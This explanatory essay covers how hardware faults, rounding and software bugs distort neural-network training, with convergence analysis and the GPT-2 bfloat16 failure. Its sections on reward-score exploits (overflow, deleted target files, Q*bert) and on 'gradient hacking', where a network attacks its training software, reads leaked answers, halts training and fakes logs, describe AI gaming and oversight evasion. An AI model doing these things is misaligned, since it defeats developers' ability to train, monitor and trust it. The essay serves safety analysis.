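The frozen fault terms leave a second gap, which Byrnes's argument doesn't address. Backpropagation treats a corrupted value as a fixed input, and it can train later weights to use that value. Suppose the network has a second weight v that multiplies a stored value z, so the prediction is 2w + vz. On a healthy machine z is always 0, so the slope for v is zero and v never changes. Now suppose a fault overwrites z with a copy of the right answer, 6. At w = 1 and v = 0 the error is still −4, but the slope for v is −4 × 6 = −24, so training increases v. With a small enough step size, training ends at w = 1.2 and v = 0.6, where the prediction is 2.4 + 3.6 = 6 and the computed loss is zero. On a healthy machine the same weights predict 2.4, so the nominal loss is 6.48.

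A network trained by backpropagation can therefore learn to rely on a fault that is already happening. It would need the missing term only to learn how to make the fault happen more often.

### Can running a network corrupt its own loss?

The first premise is partly established. Some defective circuits, like Facebook's core 59, fail only on certain numbers, and the weights help determine which numbers a chip processes. But Byrnes's scenario requires the error to corrupt the loss, one of the many numbers a training step produces, and to lower it, while every value that the backward pass uses remains correct.

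Rowhammer might seem a better candidate, because it corrupts memory that the program never wrote to. Memory cells store bits as electric charge, and rapidly switching a row of cells on and off drains charge from the rows beside it. A bit flips if enough charge drains before the memory's regular refresh restores it. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used this method to flip eight bits in total across the four memory banks they attacked on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card.

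Those eight flips took a lot of deliberate work. Lin and colleagues had to work out the undocumented layout of the memory and write code that did nothing but access chosen rows. The code had to bypass the caches, which normally absorb repeated accesses, and get around the memory's built-in defence. A simple version adapted from attacks on ordinary processors was too slow to flip any bits, reaching only about a fifth of the final code's access rate. They also assumed that error-correcting memory was switched off, and left attacks on protected memory to future work. Their card uses a different type of memory from server chips such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, so the result does not show that those chips can be attacked the same way.

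An ordinary network is poorly suited to doing this by accident. Its weights change the numbers that the chip multiplies, but the program reads the same memory in the same order whatever those numbers are. In networks that send each input through only a few of their parts, the weights do influence which memory the chip reads. Even then, the reads would have to bypass the caches and reach the right memory rows often enough between two refreshes.

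Lin and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of one weight in each of five image-recognition networks, and accuracy fell by between 56% and 80%. The flips were deliberate sabotage by a separate program running on the same card. The result supports the idea that memory corruption can change what a network computes, but it gives little reason to think that a network's own arithmetic would trigger such corruption, let alone in a way that lowers the loss.

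### Evolutionary search follows the computed score

Evolutionary search generates many candidates, measures a score for each, keeps the better ones and copies them with random changes. The procedure uses only the score the machine outputs for each candidate, so it never refers to f.

Feldt (1998), in *Generating Diverse Software Versions with Genetic Programming*, used genetic programming to create 80 control programs for a system that stops aircraft with a cable as they land. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that Feldt expected a long search but almost immediately got nearly perfect programs, which could stop even heavy bombers smoothly in simulation. The programs were applying so much force that the number representing it became too large to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore calculated no stress on the aircraft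 or the pilot and gave a perfect score.

In Feldt's simulator, the nominal stress was huge but the computed stress was zero, and the search selected controllers by the computed value. If Feldt had trained the controller by backpropagation through the same force calculation, the gradient would have pushed it toward less force below the point of overflow, because the rules for derivatives don't account for overflow and stress increases with force in that range.

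Software overflow is predictable from the program, but Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit that depended on the physical chip. Software could rewire the chip, and a string of 1,800 bits set the wiring of a 10 × 10 corner of its cells. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock. The equipment tested each of the 50 circuits in a generation on the real chip, playing it ten bursts of sound and measuring the output voltage. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit distinguished the tones perfectly.

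Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed by fixing them at constant values and checking whether performance fell. Some were necessary even though they had no wired connection to the output, even through other cells. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. According to Lehman and colleagues, the circuit worked only at the temperatures found in the lab and relied on quirks of that particular chip.

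Thompson's circuit shows that selection on measured results can use physical effects absent from the circuit diagram, as exploiting a hardware fault would require. The circuit did not itself exploit a fault, because the chip was sound and Thompson wanted the search to use whatever physics the silicon offered. The search took two to three weeks and depended on a score that rewarded very small improvements. Earlier attempts, in which Thompson scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed. Similarly, a fault that gives no advantage until the weights are exactly right would be hard to find, even for a method that follows F.

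Lehman and colleagues collected their stories by asking researchers for surprising results and choosing the best of 90 submissions, so the collection is weak evidence of how common such exploits are, but it does show how varied they can be. In one experiment, a search for repairs to faulty programs scored each candidate program by comparing its output with target files. One candidate deleted the files, which left the scoring code nothing to compare against, and it gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

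### Gradient descent is not a faster kind of trial and error

The commenter's objection to Byrnes is natural if you think of gradient descent as trying small changes and keeping those that help. *Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* (2021), a post by the forum user leogao, describes a network on which gradient descent and genetic algorithms behave in opposite ways. The network contains two identical parts and a final step that compares their outputs. If the outputs match, the step passes the result on; otherwise it outputs zero or nonsense.

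In the example with one weight per part, both weights are 1, the input is 2 and the target is 6. The network multiplies the input by the average of the weights if they are equal, and outputs 0 otherwise. It currently predicts 2, with a loss of 8. A random mutation almost always changes the two weights by different amounts, which makes the output 0 and raises the loss to 18, so evolution discards it. Backpropagation differentiates the branch that the program took. The slope is −4 for each weight, so a step size of 0.1 moves both to 1.4 and they remain equal. The network improves, and the output's drop to 0 for unequal weights does not affect the update.

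The drop in this example is part of f itself, because the designer wrote the comparison into the program, whereas a drop caused by a hardware fault exists only in F. Backpropagation misses both because it never runs the network at the neighbouring weights. For the same reason, it cannot avoid a bad region. If the register in the earlier example had read +500 between 0.9 and 1.1, backpropagation would have crossed the region in the same way.

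The difference between the methods shrinks if mutations are very small and the score changes smoothly. A tiny mutation then improves the score only if it points downhill, so selection moves the population down the slope on average. But this is still the slope of F, because selection compares scores that the machine produced.

### Rewards enter the update as recorded

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, often uses backpropagation but lacks the same protection. In Byrnes's example, a robot makes a random movement, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to make that movement again. The training algorithm can reinforce the movement without any information about why the reward arrived.

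The most common family of algorithms, called policy gradients, shows where the recorded number enters. Let p(a) be the probability that the network chooses action a, which depends on the weights, and let R(a) be the reward that the machine records. The average reward J and its gradient are

J = Σₐ p(a) R(a)

∇J = Σₐ R(a) ∇p(a) = average of R(a) ∇log p(a)

The second line uses the fact that ∇p is p times ∇log p. This lets the program estimate the gradient by sampling an action, calculating ∇log p by backpropagation and multiplying it by R. The program never differentiates whatever produced R, so R can come from a game, a test or a person. If R is wrong by some factor, the update is wrong by the same factor.

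Suppose a network chooses between two actions. The first earns a reward of 1. The second should earn 0, but it triggers a fault that makes the machine record 100. The network chooses the second action 10% of the time, with a single weight controlling the probability through a sigmoid. The average update to that weight is proportional to 0.1 × 0.9 × (100 − 1) = 8.91, which makes the second action more likely. With the correct rewards, the update would be proportional to 0.1 × 0.9 × (0 − 1) = −0.09, which would make it less likely.

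Training can reinforce the action only if the network chooses it at least once and the reward depends on it. In Byrnes's original scenario, certain weights corrupt the score whatever the network does. If the machine recorded 100 for both actions, training would reinforce them equally and the average update would be zero. Individual updates would be large and noisy but would not favour the fault. Policy gradients therefore follow the recorded reward only as far as it depends on the network's choices. Like backpropagation, they omit any direct effect of the weights on the hardware.

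Most opportunities to exploit a fault do lie in the choices a network makes, and the video game Q*bert provides an example. Lehman and colleagues describe how a team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary method to train a network to play it. The network found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without starting the next one, and the game kept awarding points. The score reached nearly a million, compared with a previous record of around 24,000. The game's original developers hadn't known about the bug. A policy-gradient method that happened on the same moves would have reinforced them too, because its updates would have used the points as recorded.

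### Choosing a checkpoint by its loss

A developer can undo the protection of backpropagation after the run by selecting a checkpoint by its logged loss. In the example with the faulty register, a run that starts at w = −0.4 moves first to 0.96, where the register reads −5, then to about 1.78, and converges correctly to 3. A developer who saves a checkpoint at every step and keeps the one with the lowest logged loss would select w = 0.96, whose nominal loss is 8.3.

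The effect is stronger if a team repeatedly copies the best of several runs and continues from the copies with different settings than if it chooses only once. This is evolutionary search in which backpropagation makes the changes, and over many rounds it favours whatever lowers F.

### Could it arise without any reward?

Byrnes's post also makes a broader claim, which he calls a low-confidence hunch. He suspects that a network trained purely to predict will not take any step for the sake of the step's effects outside the calculation, such as flipping bits in memory, because gradient descent gives it no incentive to start. He says there is an incentive when doing a little of something improves the training score and doing more improves it further.

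Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on the post that training can produce a property it never rewarded if networks with that property are simpler and therefore easier to find. He expects deceptive behaviour to arise mainly in this way. If he is right, the lack of an incentive for a behaviour is only weak evidence that training won't produce it.

Byrnes replied that both explanations can be true. A weight might have its value because this is the simplest way to do well in training, and also because the chip is vulnerable to Rowhammer and the weight is part of a strategy that exploits it. On a chip without the vulnerability, the weight would be different. Hubinger agreed that both could be true, but pointed out that this weakens Byrnes's case, because simplicity might then lead to the exploit even without an incentive.

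Byrnes and Hubinger disagreed about whether planning adds complexity. A robot that runs a factory has to plan its actions in the world, and might apply that ability to other goals. A network that only predicts doesn't need to plan actions, so Byrnes thought that a network without this ability would be simpler and equally accurate. But he anticipated the reply that planning might add no complexity, because prediction already requires abilities such as modelling the world and searching through strategies. Hubinger confirmed that this was essentially his objection. Byrnes still tended to think that planning would add complexity, though without much certainty, and neither offered evidence that would settle the question.

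For hardware faults, Hubinger's objection does not refute the narrower argument about f and F. Even if simplicity produced a network that tried to corrupt its loss, corrupting the loss register would change g no more than a failed attempt would, so backpropagation would not improve the technique. The network would have to succeed using abilities it had acquired for other reasons.

### A model that attacks the training software on purpose

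*Gradient hacking via actual hacking* (2023) considers "gradient hacking", in which a hypothetical network deliberately influences its own training. The post points out that training runs on software and hardware with bugs, whereas most discussions treat it as pure mathematics. It compares the network to a human whom aliens are training to predict alien text, and whose brain they operate on after every wrong answer. If the aliens leave the answer key where the human can see it, the human can give perfect answers and avoid the surgery without understanding it.

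In the same way, a network that found the expected outputs through some leak in the system could predict them perfectly, which would bring its loss and its updates close to zero. The updates would shrink because copying the outputs makes the prediction error zero, and therefore g as well. Setting the loss register to zero would not have this effect, because backpropagation doesn't use that number. Byrnes's argument therefore doesn't rule out exploiting a leak. Backpropagation would even strengthen weights that use one, as the example with the leaked value z shows.

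The commenters mostly questioned whether a network could do this. One looked at nanoGPT, a small teaching program for training language models that the post had linked to, and thought it looked fairly safe from bugs that certain numbers trigger in simple tensor operations. The commenter saw more risk in the surrounding software. If someone displayed a saved model as text in a vulnerable terminal program, a network with precise control over a few hundred bytes of its own weights could attack the machine. The post's author thought the complicated software that logs and analyses a large training run was a more likely route, since a network could reach that software through its outputs without controlling its weights.

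Another commenter called the plan overkill, because a network that had taken over the computer could simply stop the training and write fake logs. The author answered that finding a leak might require only ordinary programming skill, while taking over the machine unnoticed would require more. A third commenter doubted the difference in skill was so large, and thought a system able to read the answer key could probably compromise the whole training environment.

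These exchanges, from 2021 and 2023, rest on reasoning alone. Byrnes did not treat backpropagation as a defence against a capable adversary. He wrote that developers would need to give a system safe motives before it could attack its training environment, and that he disliked depending on such a race.

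## How far a wrong gradient moves training from the minimum

Training cannot exploit most defects. They only put an error into g, and a developer who wants the minimum of f needs to know how far that error moves the weights and how much nominal loss it adds. Both depend on the size of the error, how often it occurs and whether it stays in the same direction.

### Single, constant and random errors

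Close to a minimum w*, most smooth losses look like a parabola:

f(w) = f(w*) + ½h(w − w*)²

Here h is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes with w, and the correct gradient is h(w − w*). Let d = w − w* be the distance from the minimum and e the error in g at a given step. One step of gradient descent with step size η gives

d ← (1 − ηh)d − ηe

Without an error, each step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηh, so training converges as long as ηh is between 0 and 2.

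A single error E in the gradient shifts the weight by −ηE. Each later step multiplies that shift by 1 − ηh, so after k more steps it is −ηE(1 − ηh)ᵏ. The one-weight network from the earlier examples has h = 4 and w* = 3, and with η = 0.1 the factor is 0.6. If the backward signal has the wrong sign once, at w = 1, then g is +8 instead of −8, the error is 16, and w moves to 0.2 instead of 1.8. Ten steps later, the healthy run is at 2.993 and the faulty run is at 2.983. The gap has shrunk from 1.6 to 0.01, and the error has set training back by less than two steps.

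A constant error b adds a new shift of −ηb at every step while the older shifts fade. Their sum is

−ηb(1 + (1 − ηh) + (1 − ηh)² + …) = −b/h

The step size doesn't affect where training stops, because with smaller steps each error shifts w less but the shift takes longer to fade. Training stops at w* − b/h, where the nominal loss is b²/(2h) above its minimum. A fault that always adds 1 to the prediction adds 2 to the gradient, so b = 2. With h = 4, the shift and the excess loss are both 0.5, which matches the earlier result of w = 2.5. If the error varies with w, the shift is still b/h, with b measured where training stops. The multiplier that returns 10% too much causes a gradient error of 0.4w. Training then stops at w = 2.73, where the error is 1.09, so the shift is 1.09/4, or 0.27.

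Gradient noise, which averages to zero, makes the weight wander around the minimum. If the noise has variance σ² and is independent from step to step, each step adds η²σ² to the variance of d, and the pull towards the minimum removes a fixed share of what is already there. The two balance at

variance of d = ησ² / (h(2 − ηh))

The average excess loss is ησ²/(2(2 − ηh)), which shrinks as the step size η shrinks. If a fault randomly adds +1 or −1 to the prediction, the gradient error is ±2, so its variance σ² is 4.

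| Error in g | Result with η = 0.1 | Result with η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 16, once | shift of 1.6, under 1% left after 10 steps | shift of 0.16, under 1% left after 113 steps |
| 2, at every step | excess loss 0.5 | excess loss 0.5 |
| +2 or −2 at random | average excess loss 0.125 | average excess loss 0.01 |

Reducing the step size therefore helps against noise but does nothing against bias.

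In a network with many weights, the curvature of the loss differs between directions, and a constant gradient error moves training furthest in the direction where the loss is flattest. With an error of b = 2 and a curvature of h = 0.04, training stops 50 units from the minimum, where the excess loss is 50. It approaches that point slowly, covering about 16 units in the first 100 steps at a learning rate of η = 0.1, so the damage also depends on how long the fault lasts.

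### What the general theorems require

Real losses are not parabolas, but similar results hold under weaker assumptions. *Gradient Convergence in Gradient Methods with Errors* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 2000) studies step sizes that shrink over time, such as 1/t at step t. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that training can cover any distance and the effect of early errors can fade. Their squares must have a finite sum, which limits the accumulated noise. The gradient also must not change arbitrarily fast between nearby weights.

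Under these conditions, the theorem allows two types of error. A systematic error must shrink at least in proportion to the step size. A random error must have an average of zero given everything that has happened so far, and its variance may grow no faster than the squared gradient. With such errors, the loss either falls without limit or converges, in which case its gradient goes to zero. The theorem doesn't require the loss to be convex (bowl-shaped), but it doesn't guarantee a minimum, because the gradient is also zero at saddle points and maxima. A permanent fault that adds the same b at every step meets neither requirement for the error.

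For convex losses, *First-order methods of smooth convex optimization with inexact oracle* (Devolder, Glineur and Nesterov, 2011) considers an "inexact oracle", a procedure that returns an approximate loss and gradient at any requested point. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) restates the definition. The loss and gradient returned at a point y define a straight line, or a plane if there are several weights. At every point x, this line or plane must not lie above the true loss f, or below it by more than (L/2)‖x − y‖² + a, where L limits the curvature and a is the accuracy. The squared error in the gradient is then at most 2aL.

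Devolder and colleagues found that fast gradient methods, which use earlier steps to speed up convergence, are no longer always better than the simple method when the oracle is inexact. They proved that fast methods, unlike simple ones, necessarily accumulate errors. But the definition of an inexact oracle is too strict for many hardware faults, because it limits the error in the loss and the gradient together and at every point.

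The conditions used by Ajalloeian and Stich suit hardware faults better. They write g as the correct gradient plus a bias b, which may depend on the weights, plus zero-mean noise with variance σ². (Their noise may also grow with the gradient, which is left out here.) The bias must satisfy

‖b‖² ≤ r‖∇f‖² + ζ², with r < 1

The first term on the right shrinks as training approaches a minimum, and ζ² is the part that remains. They also assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which the squared gradient is at least 2μ times the excess loss for some positive μ. A small gradient then guarantees a small excess loss. With a small enough fixed step size, the expected excess loss eventually falls to at most

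(ζ² + ηLσ²) / (2μ(1 − r))

For the parabola with a constant error, this reduces to the exact value, b²/(2h). For the random ±2 error with η = 0.1, it gives 0.2, while the exact value is 0.125.

If ζ is zero, training still reaches the minimum for any r below 1, but more slowly the closer r is to 1. Top-k compression, for example, sends only the k largest entries of the gradient between machines and replaces the rest with zeros. Ajalloeian and Stich trained an image-recognition network this way on CIFAR-10, keeping 1% of the entries, and it reached the same training error as without compression, but later. If a defect instead sets the same entry to zero at every step, the corresponding weight never moves, and the bias can be as large as the gradient, so r is not below 1. A permanently reversed sign makes the bias twice as large as the gradient, and training diverged in the one-weight example.

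If the loss doesn't satisfy the PL condition, a biased gradient can move training arbitrarily far from the minimum. Ajalloeian and Stich give the example of the Huber loss, which is a parabola near its minimum but a straight line with a slope of 1 or −1 further out. The correct slope never exceeds 1, so if a bias of −2 is added to every gradient, g is always negative and w increases forever. On the earlier parabola, training stopped at b/h only because the correct gradient grew until it cancelled the error.

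They also tested a constant bias on a quadratic loss with ten weights. When the gradients were noisy, a small bias made no visible difference to how close training came to the minimum. In a real run, the noise from using a few examples at a time could hide a small hardware bias in the same way. Lowering the step size would reduce the noise, which would reveal the bias but not remove it.

### Errors that start inside the network

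In these theorems, the error is added to a finished gradient. But a fault in an early operation also changes the inputs of every later operation, and so changes their slopes. Kong and colleagues used the perturbed step described earlier to analyse errors that start inside the forward and backward passes. They assume that the loss is smooth and that the operations' slopes are bounded and change at a limited rate.

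Their first theorem bounds the squared error in g by a weighted sum of the squared errors in the individual operations. The weights can grow exponentially with the number of layers. If every layer has a slope of 1.5, a backward error that passes through 20 layers grows by a factor of about 3,300, but with slopes of 0.9 it shrinks to 12% of its size. Forward errors do the most damage when they start near the input, and backward errors when they start near the output, because they then pass through the most layers.

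The bound can greatly overestimate how much errors grow with depth. For backward errors, it contains a factor of 3C² per layer, where C is the largest slope allowed. If every slope is exactly 1, an error passes through without growing, yet after 20 layers the bound contains a term of 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion. The theorem shows how errors can compound but doesn't give the amount by which they will in a particular network.

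Random errors in the backward pass that average to zero also average to zero in the gradient g, because the backward pass multiplies the signal by slopes that the forward pass has already fixed. Random errors in the forward pass can bias g even if they average to zero, because they pass through curved functions.

In the earlier sigmoid example, a fault that changes an input of 0 to +a or −a at random makes the slope too small at every step, so averaging over many steps can't correct the error.

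The slope is s(y)(1 − s(y)), where s(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ). For small a, it is too small by about a²/16. With a = 0.2 it is 0.2475 instead of 0.25, an error of 1%, and with a = 0.4 it is 0.2403, an error of nearly 4%. Doubling the fault roughly quadruples the bias, so the squared bias grows with the fourth power of the fault. Kong and colleagues prove a bound for the bias of g that has the same fourth power.

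With only one training example, a fault that only makes the slope too small slows training but doesn't move the minimum. With several examples, the fault usually reduces their slopes by different amounts, which changes how much each example counts towards the gradient. Training then stops at a different point.

### How many errors training can tolerate

Kong and colleagues then ask how small or rare the errors must be for plain gradient descent to converge at its usual rate. Without errors and with a suitable step size, the average squared gradient over T steps falls in proportion to 1/√T. Under the PL condition, the excess loss falls in proportion to ln T/T.

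If errors occur at every step, the 1/√T rate holds when the average forward and backward errors are at most proportional to T^(−1/4). Individual forward errors must be at most proportional to T^(−1/8), but individual backward errors can stay the same size however long the run. A run 10,000 times as long would need average errors a tenth as large and individual forward errors about a third as large. The requirements are stricter under the PL condition because the usual rate is faster.

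When errors are occasional and fixed in size, the limit is on how many can occur. The table shows how this limit grows with T, ignoring constant factors.

| Type of loss | Do the errors average to zero? | Forward errors | Backward errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| any smooth loss | yes | √T | T |
| any smooth loss | no | √T | √T |
| PL condition | yes | a fixed number | T |
| PL condition | no | a fixed number | a fixed number |

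The fixed numbers look severe because they cover the worst case, in which all the errors occur at the end of the run. Under the PL condition, earlier errors add less to the bound, as in the parabola example. With a suitable step size, an error halfway through a run of a million steps adds about a thousandth as much as one at the end. All these limits are sufficient conditions, so exceeding them doesn't mean training will fail.

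Training tolerates backward errors better than forward errors only when the backward errors average to zero. In the fault-injection experiments in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, backward faults were much more harmful than forward ones. This is compatible with the greater tolerance for backward errors, because nothing makes a defective circuit's errors cancel out over time. Without that cancellation, the limits in the table are the same for both passes.

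The table also applies to gradient spikes, steps on which the gradient is suddenly far from its correct value. Kong and colleagues show one run that recovers quickly from a large spike and another that never recovers from a smaller one. The size of a spike is therefore a poor predictor of whether training will recover.

When the loss is a parabola, training recovers from a single spike of any finite height, and the recovery time grows only with the logarithm of the height. If a flipped exponent bit turned g into 2.6 × 10³⁸ for one step, the one-weight network with η = 0.1 would return to within 0.01 of its earlier path after about 180 steps. A real network's loss is not a parabola over such distances. The theorems apply only if their limits on slope and curvature hold wherever training goes, so they don't cover a spike that throws the weights into a region where the loss is much steeper.

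### Experiments with ten weights

Kong and colleagues tested these predictions on logistic regression, a simple method for sorting examples into two classes. They trained a model with ten weights on 2,000 artificial examples for 200,000 steps per run. They added random errors to the model's output in the forward pass or to the matching signal in the backward pass, and measured how small the gradient of the nominal loss became.

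When the backward errors averaged to zero, smaller step sizes brought the gradient closer to zero at every error size tested. When the forward errors averaged to zero, smaller steps helped in the same way only if the errors were small. Larger forward errors left the gradient at a level that smaller steps could not lower. Backward errors that did not average to zero also left the gradient at such a level, which rose with the size of the errors. When forward errors occurred only at intervals, the level fell as the intervals grew longer.

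These results support the distinction between noise and bias and confirm that curved functions can turn noise into bias. But the model's loss is a chain of only two operations, so the experiment can't show how errors compound over dozens of layers. The injected errors had a fixed maximum size and did not depend on the weights, whereas a hardware fault may be rare, enormous and weight-dependent. The artificial sampling noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001, and the larger noise in ordinary training might hide the same bias. Kong and colleagues used plain gradient descent and left momentum and adaptive step sizes to future work.

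### Averaging and clipping

Large training runs average the gradients of many machines before each update. If one of n machines makes an error E, the averaged gradient is wrong by E/n. With 100 machines, the constant error of 2 becomes 0.02, which moves the stopping point by 0.005 instead of 0.5. The excess loss falls by a factor of n², from 0.5 to 0.00005.

Averaging gradients across machines doesn't help against a flip of the top exponent bit. For an ordinary bfloat16 number below 1, this flip multiplies the value by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If one machine's gradient contains such a value, averaging it over 1,000 or even a million machines still leaves an error far larger than the other machines' combined contribution. If the fault occurs in the averaging itself, the resulting error isn't divided at all.

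Many training programs also clip the gradient, scaling the whole vector down to a limit c if it is longer than that. In plain gradient descent, this keeps every step to a length of at most ηc. Clipping does not correct the direction, so a reversed gradient, which has the same length as the correct one, stays reversed. If a single entry is wrong and huge, scaling shrinks all the correct entries to almost nothing, so one weight moves by nearly ηc and the others hardly move. One such step does little harm, but a fault that repeats it at every step would stop almost all useful training.

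Very large values can also break the clipping calculation. Clipping routines usually measure the gradient's length by squaring every entry, adding the squares and taking the square root. In 32-bit arithmetic, the square of any number above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ overflows to infinity. A simple clipping routine then multiplies the gradient by c divided by infinity, which is zero, and the update is lost. If an entry is itself infinite, the routine multiplies infinity by zero and gets NaN.

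Neither clipping nor averaging removes a small constant bias in the gradient. Clipping has no effect near the point where training stops, because the computed gradient g is close to zero there.

### What Adam remembers

Adam, a widely used optimiser for large networks, keeps two running averages for every weight. Without its start-up correction and the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, a common version is

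p ← 0.9p + 0.1g

q ← 0.999q + 0.001g²

w ← w − ηp/√q

The average p smooths the gradient, and √q measures its typical size, so a weight with a steady gradient moves by η per step. An error in g enters both averages, so it affects later updates even if g is correct from then on.

Suppose a weight's gradient is 1 at every step except one, where a fault makes it 1,000. The table shows the effect on the weight's updates.

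| Steps since the error | p | q | Size of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.9 | 1,001 | 3.19η |
| 10 | 35.8 | 991 | 1.14η |
| 50 | 1.5 | 952 | 0.05η |
| 100 | 1.0 | 906 | 0.03η |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 369 | 0.05η |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 7.7 | 0.36η |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 0.98η |

The updates are too large at first, but Adam limits their effect. The error increases √q as well as p, so even a much larger error would move the weight by only about 32η in total. Plain gradient descent would move the weight by ηE, which here is almost 1,000η.

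The lasting effect is that the weight almost stops changing. The error fades from p within about 50 steps but stays in q, the second average, for thousands. After 5,000 steps, the updates are still only about a third of their normal size. Some teams use a decay rate of 0.95 instead of 0.999 for q, which shortens the recovery to a few hundred steps.

The flipped exponent bit is worse, because the square of 2.6 × 10³⁸ overflows. If the program neither clips the gradient nor checks for infinite values, q becomes infinite and stays infinite, because 0.999 times infinity is infinity. Every later gradient update to that weight is then zero, so the weight is frozen until someone resets the optimiser. Checking the weights for NaNs would not reveal the problem, since the weight itself is an ordinary number.

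Adam doesn't remove a constant bias either. It can settle only where p is zero, which requires the returned gradient to average zero. With the fault that always adds 1 to the prediction, that point is still w = 2.5.

### When there is more than one minimum

A temporary error can only delay training on the parabola, which has one minimum, but it may send a neural network's training to a different minimum because the network's loss has many.

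The loss f(w) = ¼(w² − 1)² has two minima, at w = −1 and w = 1, both with zero loss. Its gradient is w³ − w. A fault-free run that starts at w = 0.1 with learning rate η = 0.1 moves first to 0.11 and eventually to 1. If an error adds 2 to the first gradient, the run moves to −0.09, and correct gradients then take it to −1. The difference between the two runs grows from 0.2 after the first step to 2. Near w = 0 the curvature h is about −1, so the factor 1 − ηh is about 1.1 and each step there increases the difference by about 10%.

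The same error has almost no effect if it occurs after the run has reached w = 1. The curvature there is 2, so each later step multiplies the shift of 0.2 by about 0.8, and the shift fades. The error would have to be more than five times as large to push the weight to the other side.

The run that ended at −1 missed its target weights by 2, but its nominal loss is as low as the healthy run's. The theorems for non-convex losses don't distinguish the two outcomes, because they guarantee only that the gradient becomes small, and it is zero at both minima. For a real network, "missing the minimum" should therefore mean ending with a higher nominal loss than a healthy run would have reached.

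A difference in weights does not by itself show that a fault made training worse, since two healthy runs can also drift apart when their machines add numbers in a different order. It is useful to compare the faulty run's nominal loss, computed on sound hardware, with the range of losses that several healthy runs reach. A temporary error may leave the loss within that range even if the weights are completely different. A constant bias b in the gradient still raises the loss by about b²/(2h) above whichever minimum training approaches, where h is the curvature at that minimum.

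## Rounding errors and software bugs on healthy hardware

A biased gradient does the same damage whether or not the chip is defective. On sound hardware, it can come from rounding or from a software bug. A working chip stores 4.704 as 4.71875 in bfloat16 because the format has no closer number. Software bugs can give a working chip the wrong instructions. They can occur in a compiler, which translates a model's code into faster instructions, or in a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on the GPU.

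Adept found its faulty machine by running the same job on every machine and comparing the answers, which works because a defect affects only one chip. This method can't detect rounding errors or software bugs, because identical chips running the same code all produce the same wrong answer. Detecting those errors requires comparing runs that use different arithmetic or different code.

| Source of the error | Same program on an identical sound chip | Comparison that can expose it |
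|---|---|---|
| defective chip | different answer | another chip |
| rounding | same answer | higher precision |
| compiler or kernel bug | same answer | uncompiled or independently written code |

### When rounding is noise and when it is bias

Bfloat16 has only seven fraction bits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers are wide, about 0.008 for numbers between 1 and 2 and about 0.03 for numbers between 4 and 8. The chip rounds each result to the nearest number it can store. If the exact results are spread evenly across the gaps, the rounding errors average to zero and act as noise. The sum of 10,000 such independent errors is typically about 100 times the size of one error, but about 10,000 times that size if all the errors have the same sign.

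Rounding becomes biased when the exact results keep falling in the same part of the gap between two representable numbers. Suppose a program keeps a running total in bfloat16, starting from 1, and repeatedly adds 0.003. The exact sum, 1.003, is closer to 1 than to the next number, 1.0078, so it rounds back to 1. After 1,000 additions the total is still 1, when it should be 4. Training software usually avoids this by keeping a copy of the weights in FP32, but rounding inside the network can still be biased.

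When a result is exactly halfway between two neighbours, the usual rule, "ties to even", picks the neighbour whose last bit is 0, which sends about half of the ties each way. Ties are common. For example, two bfloat16 numbers between 2 and 4 add up to a number between 4 and 8, where the gaps between representable numbers are twice as wide, so about half of the sums land exactly on a midpoint.

### How rounding made GPT-2 training explode

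For more than two years, people training the small language model GPT-2 in bfloat16 with FlashAttention reported that the loss suddenly exploded after several thousand steps. FlashAttention is a fast way to compute attention, the operation a language model uses to combine information from different tokens (words or pieces of words). Qiu and Yao (2025) reproduced the failure in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* and traced it to biased rounding.

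For each token, attention computes a row of scores, one for every token it can draw on. It subtracts the largest score from the whole row and takes exponentials, which gives factors between 0 and 1. It then multiplies each token's value vector by its factor, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the factors. The result is the output O. In the backward pass, FlashAttention saves work by computing a single number D for each token, the sum of O's entries multiplied by their backward signals, and uses it to calculate the gradients of the scores. (Qiu and Yao call this number δ.)

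Qiu and Yao replayed the same data in the same order and changed one part of the computation at a time. Replacing FlashAttention in only the second layer prevented the explosion. So did computing O in FP32 in six of that layer's twelve attention heads. Training was also stable when they left the forward pass unchanged and recomputed O in FP32 only to obtain D. The later layers and the loss still used the rounded O in that version, so the damage came through g, not through an error in F.

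The error begins when two or more scores tie for the largest in their row. Their factors are then exactly e⁰ = 1, so the products equal the value entries, which are already bfloat16 numbers. In the feature that Qiu and Yao examined, most of these entries were negative. The chip adds the products in FP32 and rounds only the final result to bfloat16. Many sums of these entries alone would fall exactly halfway between two adjacent bfloat16 numbers, but small contributions from other tokens, also mostly negative, push the total just past the midpoint, so it rounds away from zero.

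In the paper's worked example, the exact sum is −4.70399, which lies between the bfloat16 numbers −4.6875 and −4.71875. Their midpoint is −4.703125. The tie rule would have rounded a sum exactly at the midpoint to −4.6875, but this sum is 0.0009 below the midpoint, so the chip stores −4.71875, an error of about −0.015. Sums that don't land near a midpoint have much smaller errors, so on average O is too negative.

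The backward signal for this feature also tends to be negative. A negative error multiplied by a negative signal is positive, which makes D too large. The error then enters the gradient of the query weights, which help determine the scores:

error in g = −α Σₜ (error in Dₜ) Rₜ

Here α is a constant and Rₜ is a matrix that depends on token t. Qiu and Yao found that these matrices were similar across tokens and training steps, and that the summed error in D was consistently positive over the 100 steps they tracked before the failure. The updates therefore kept pushing the weights in the same wrong direction, whereas contributions from unrelated matrices would mostly have cancelled. The weights and the values inside the network grew abnormally large, and the loss exploded.

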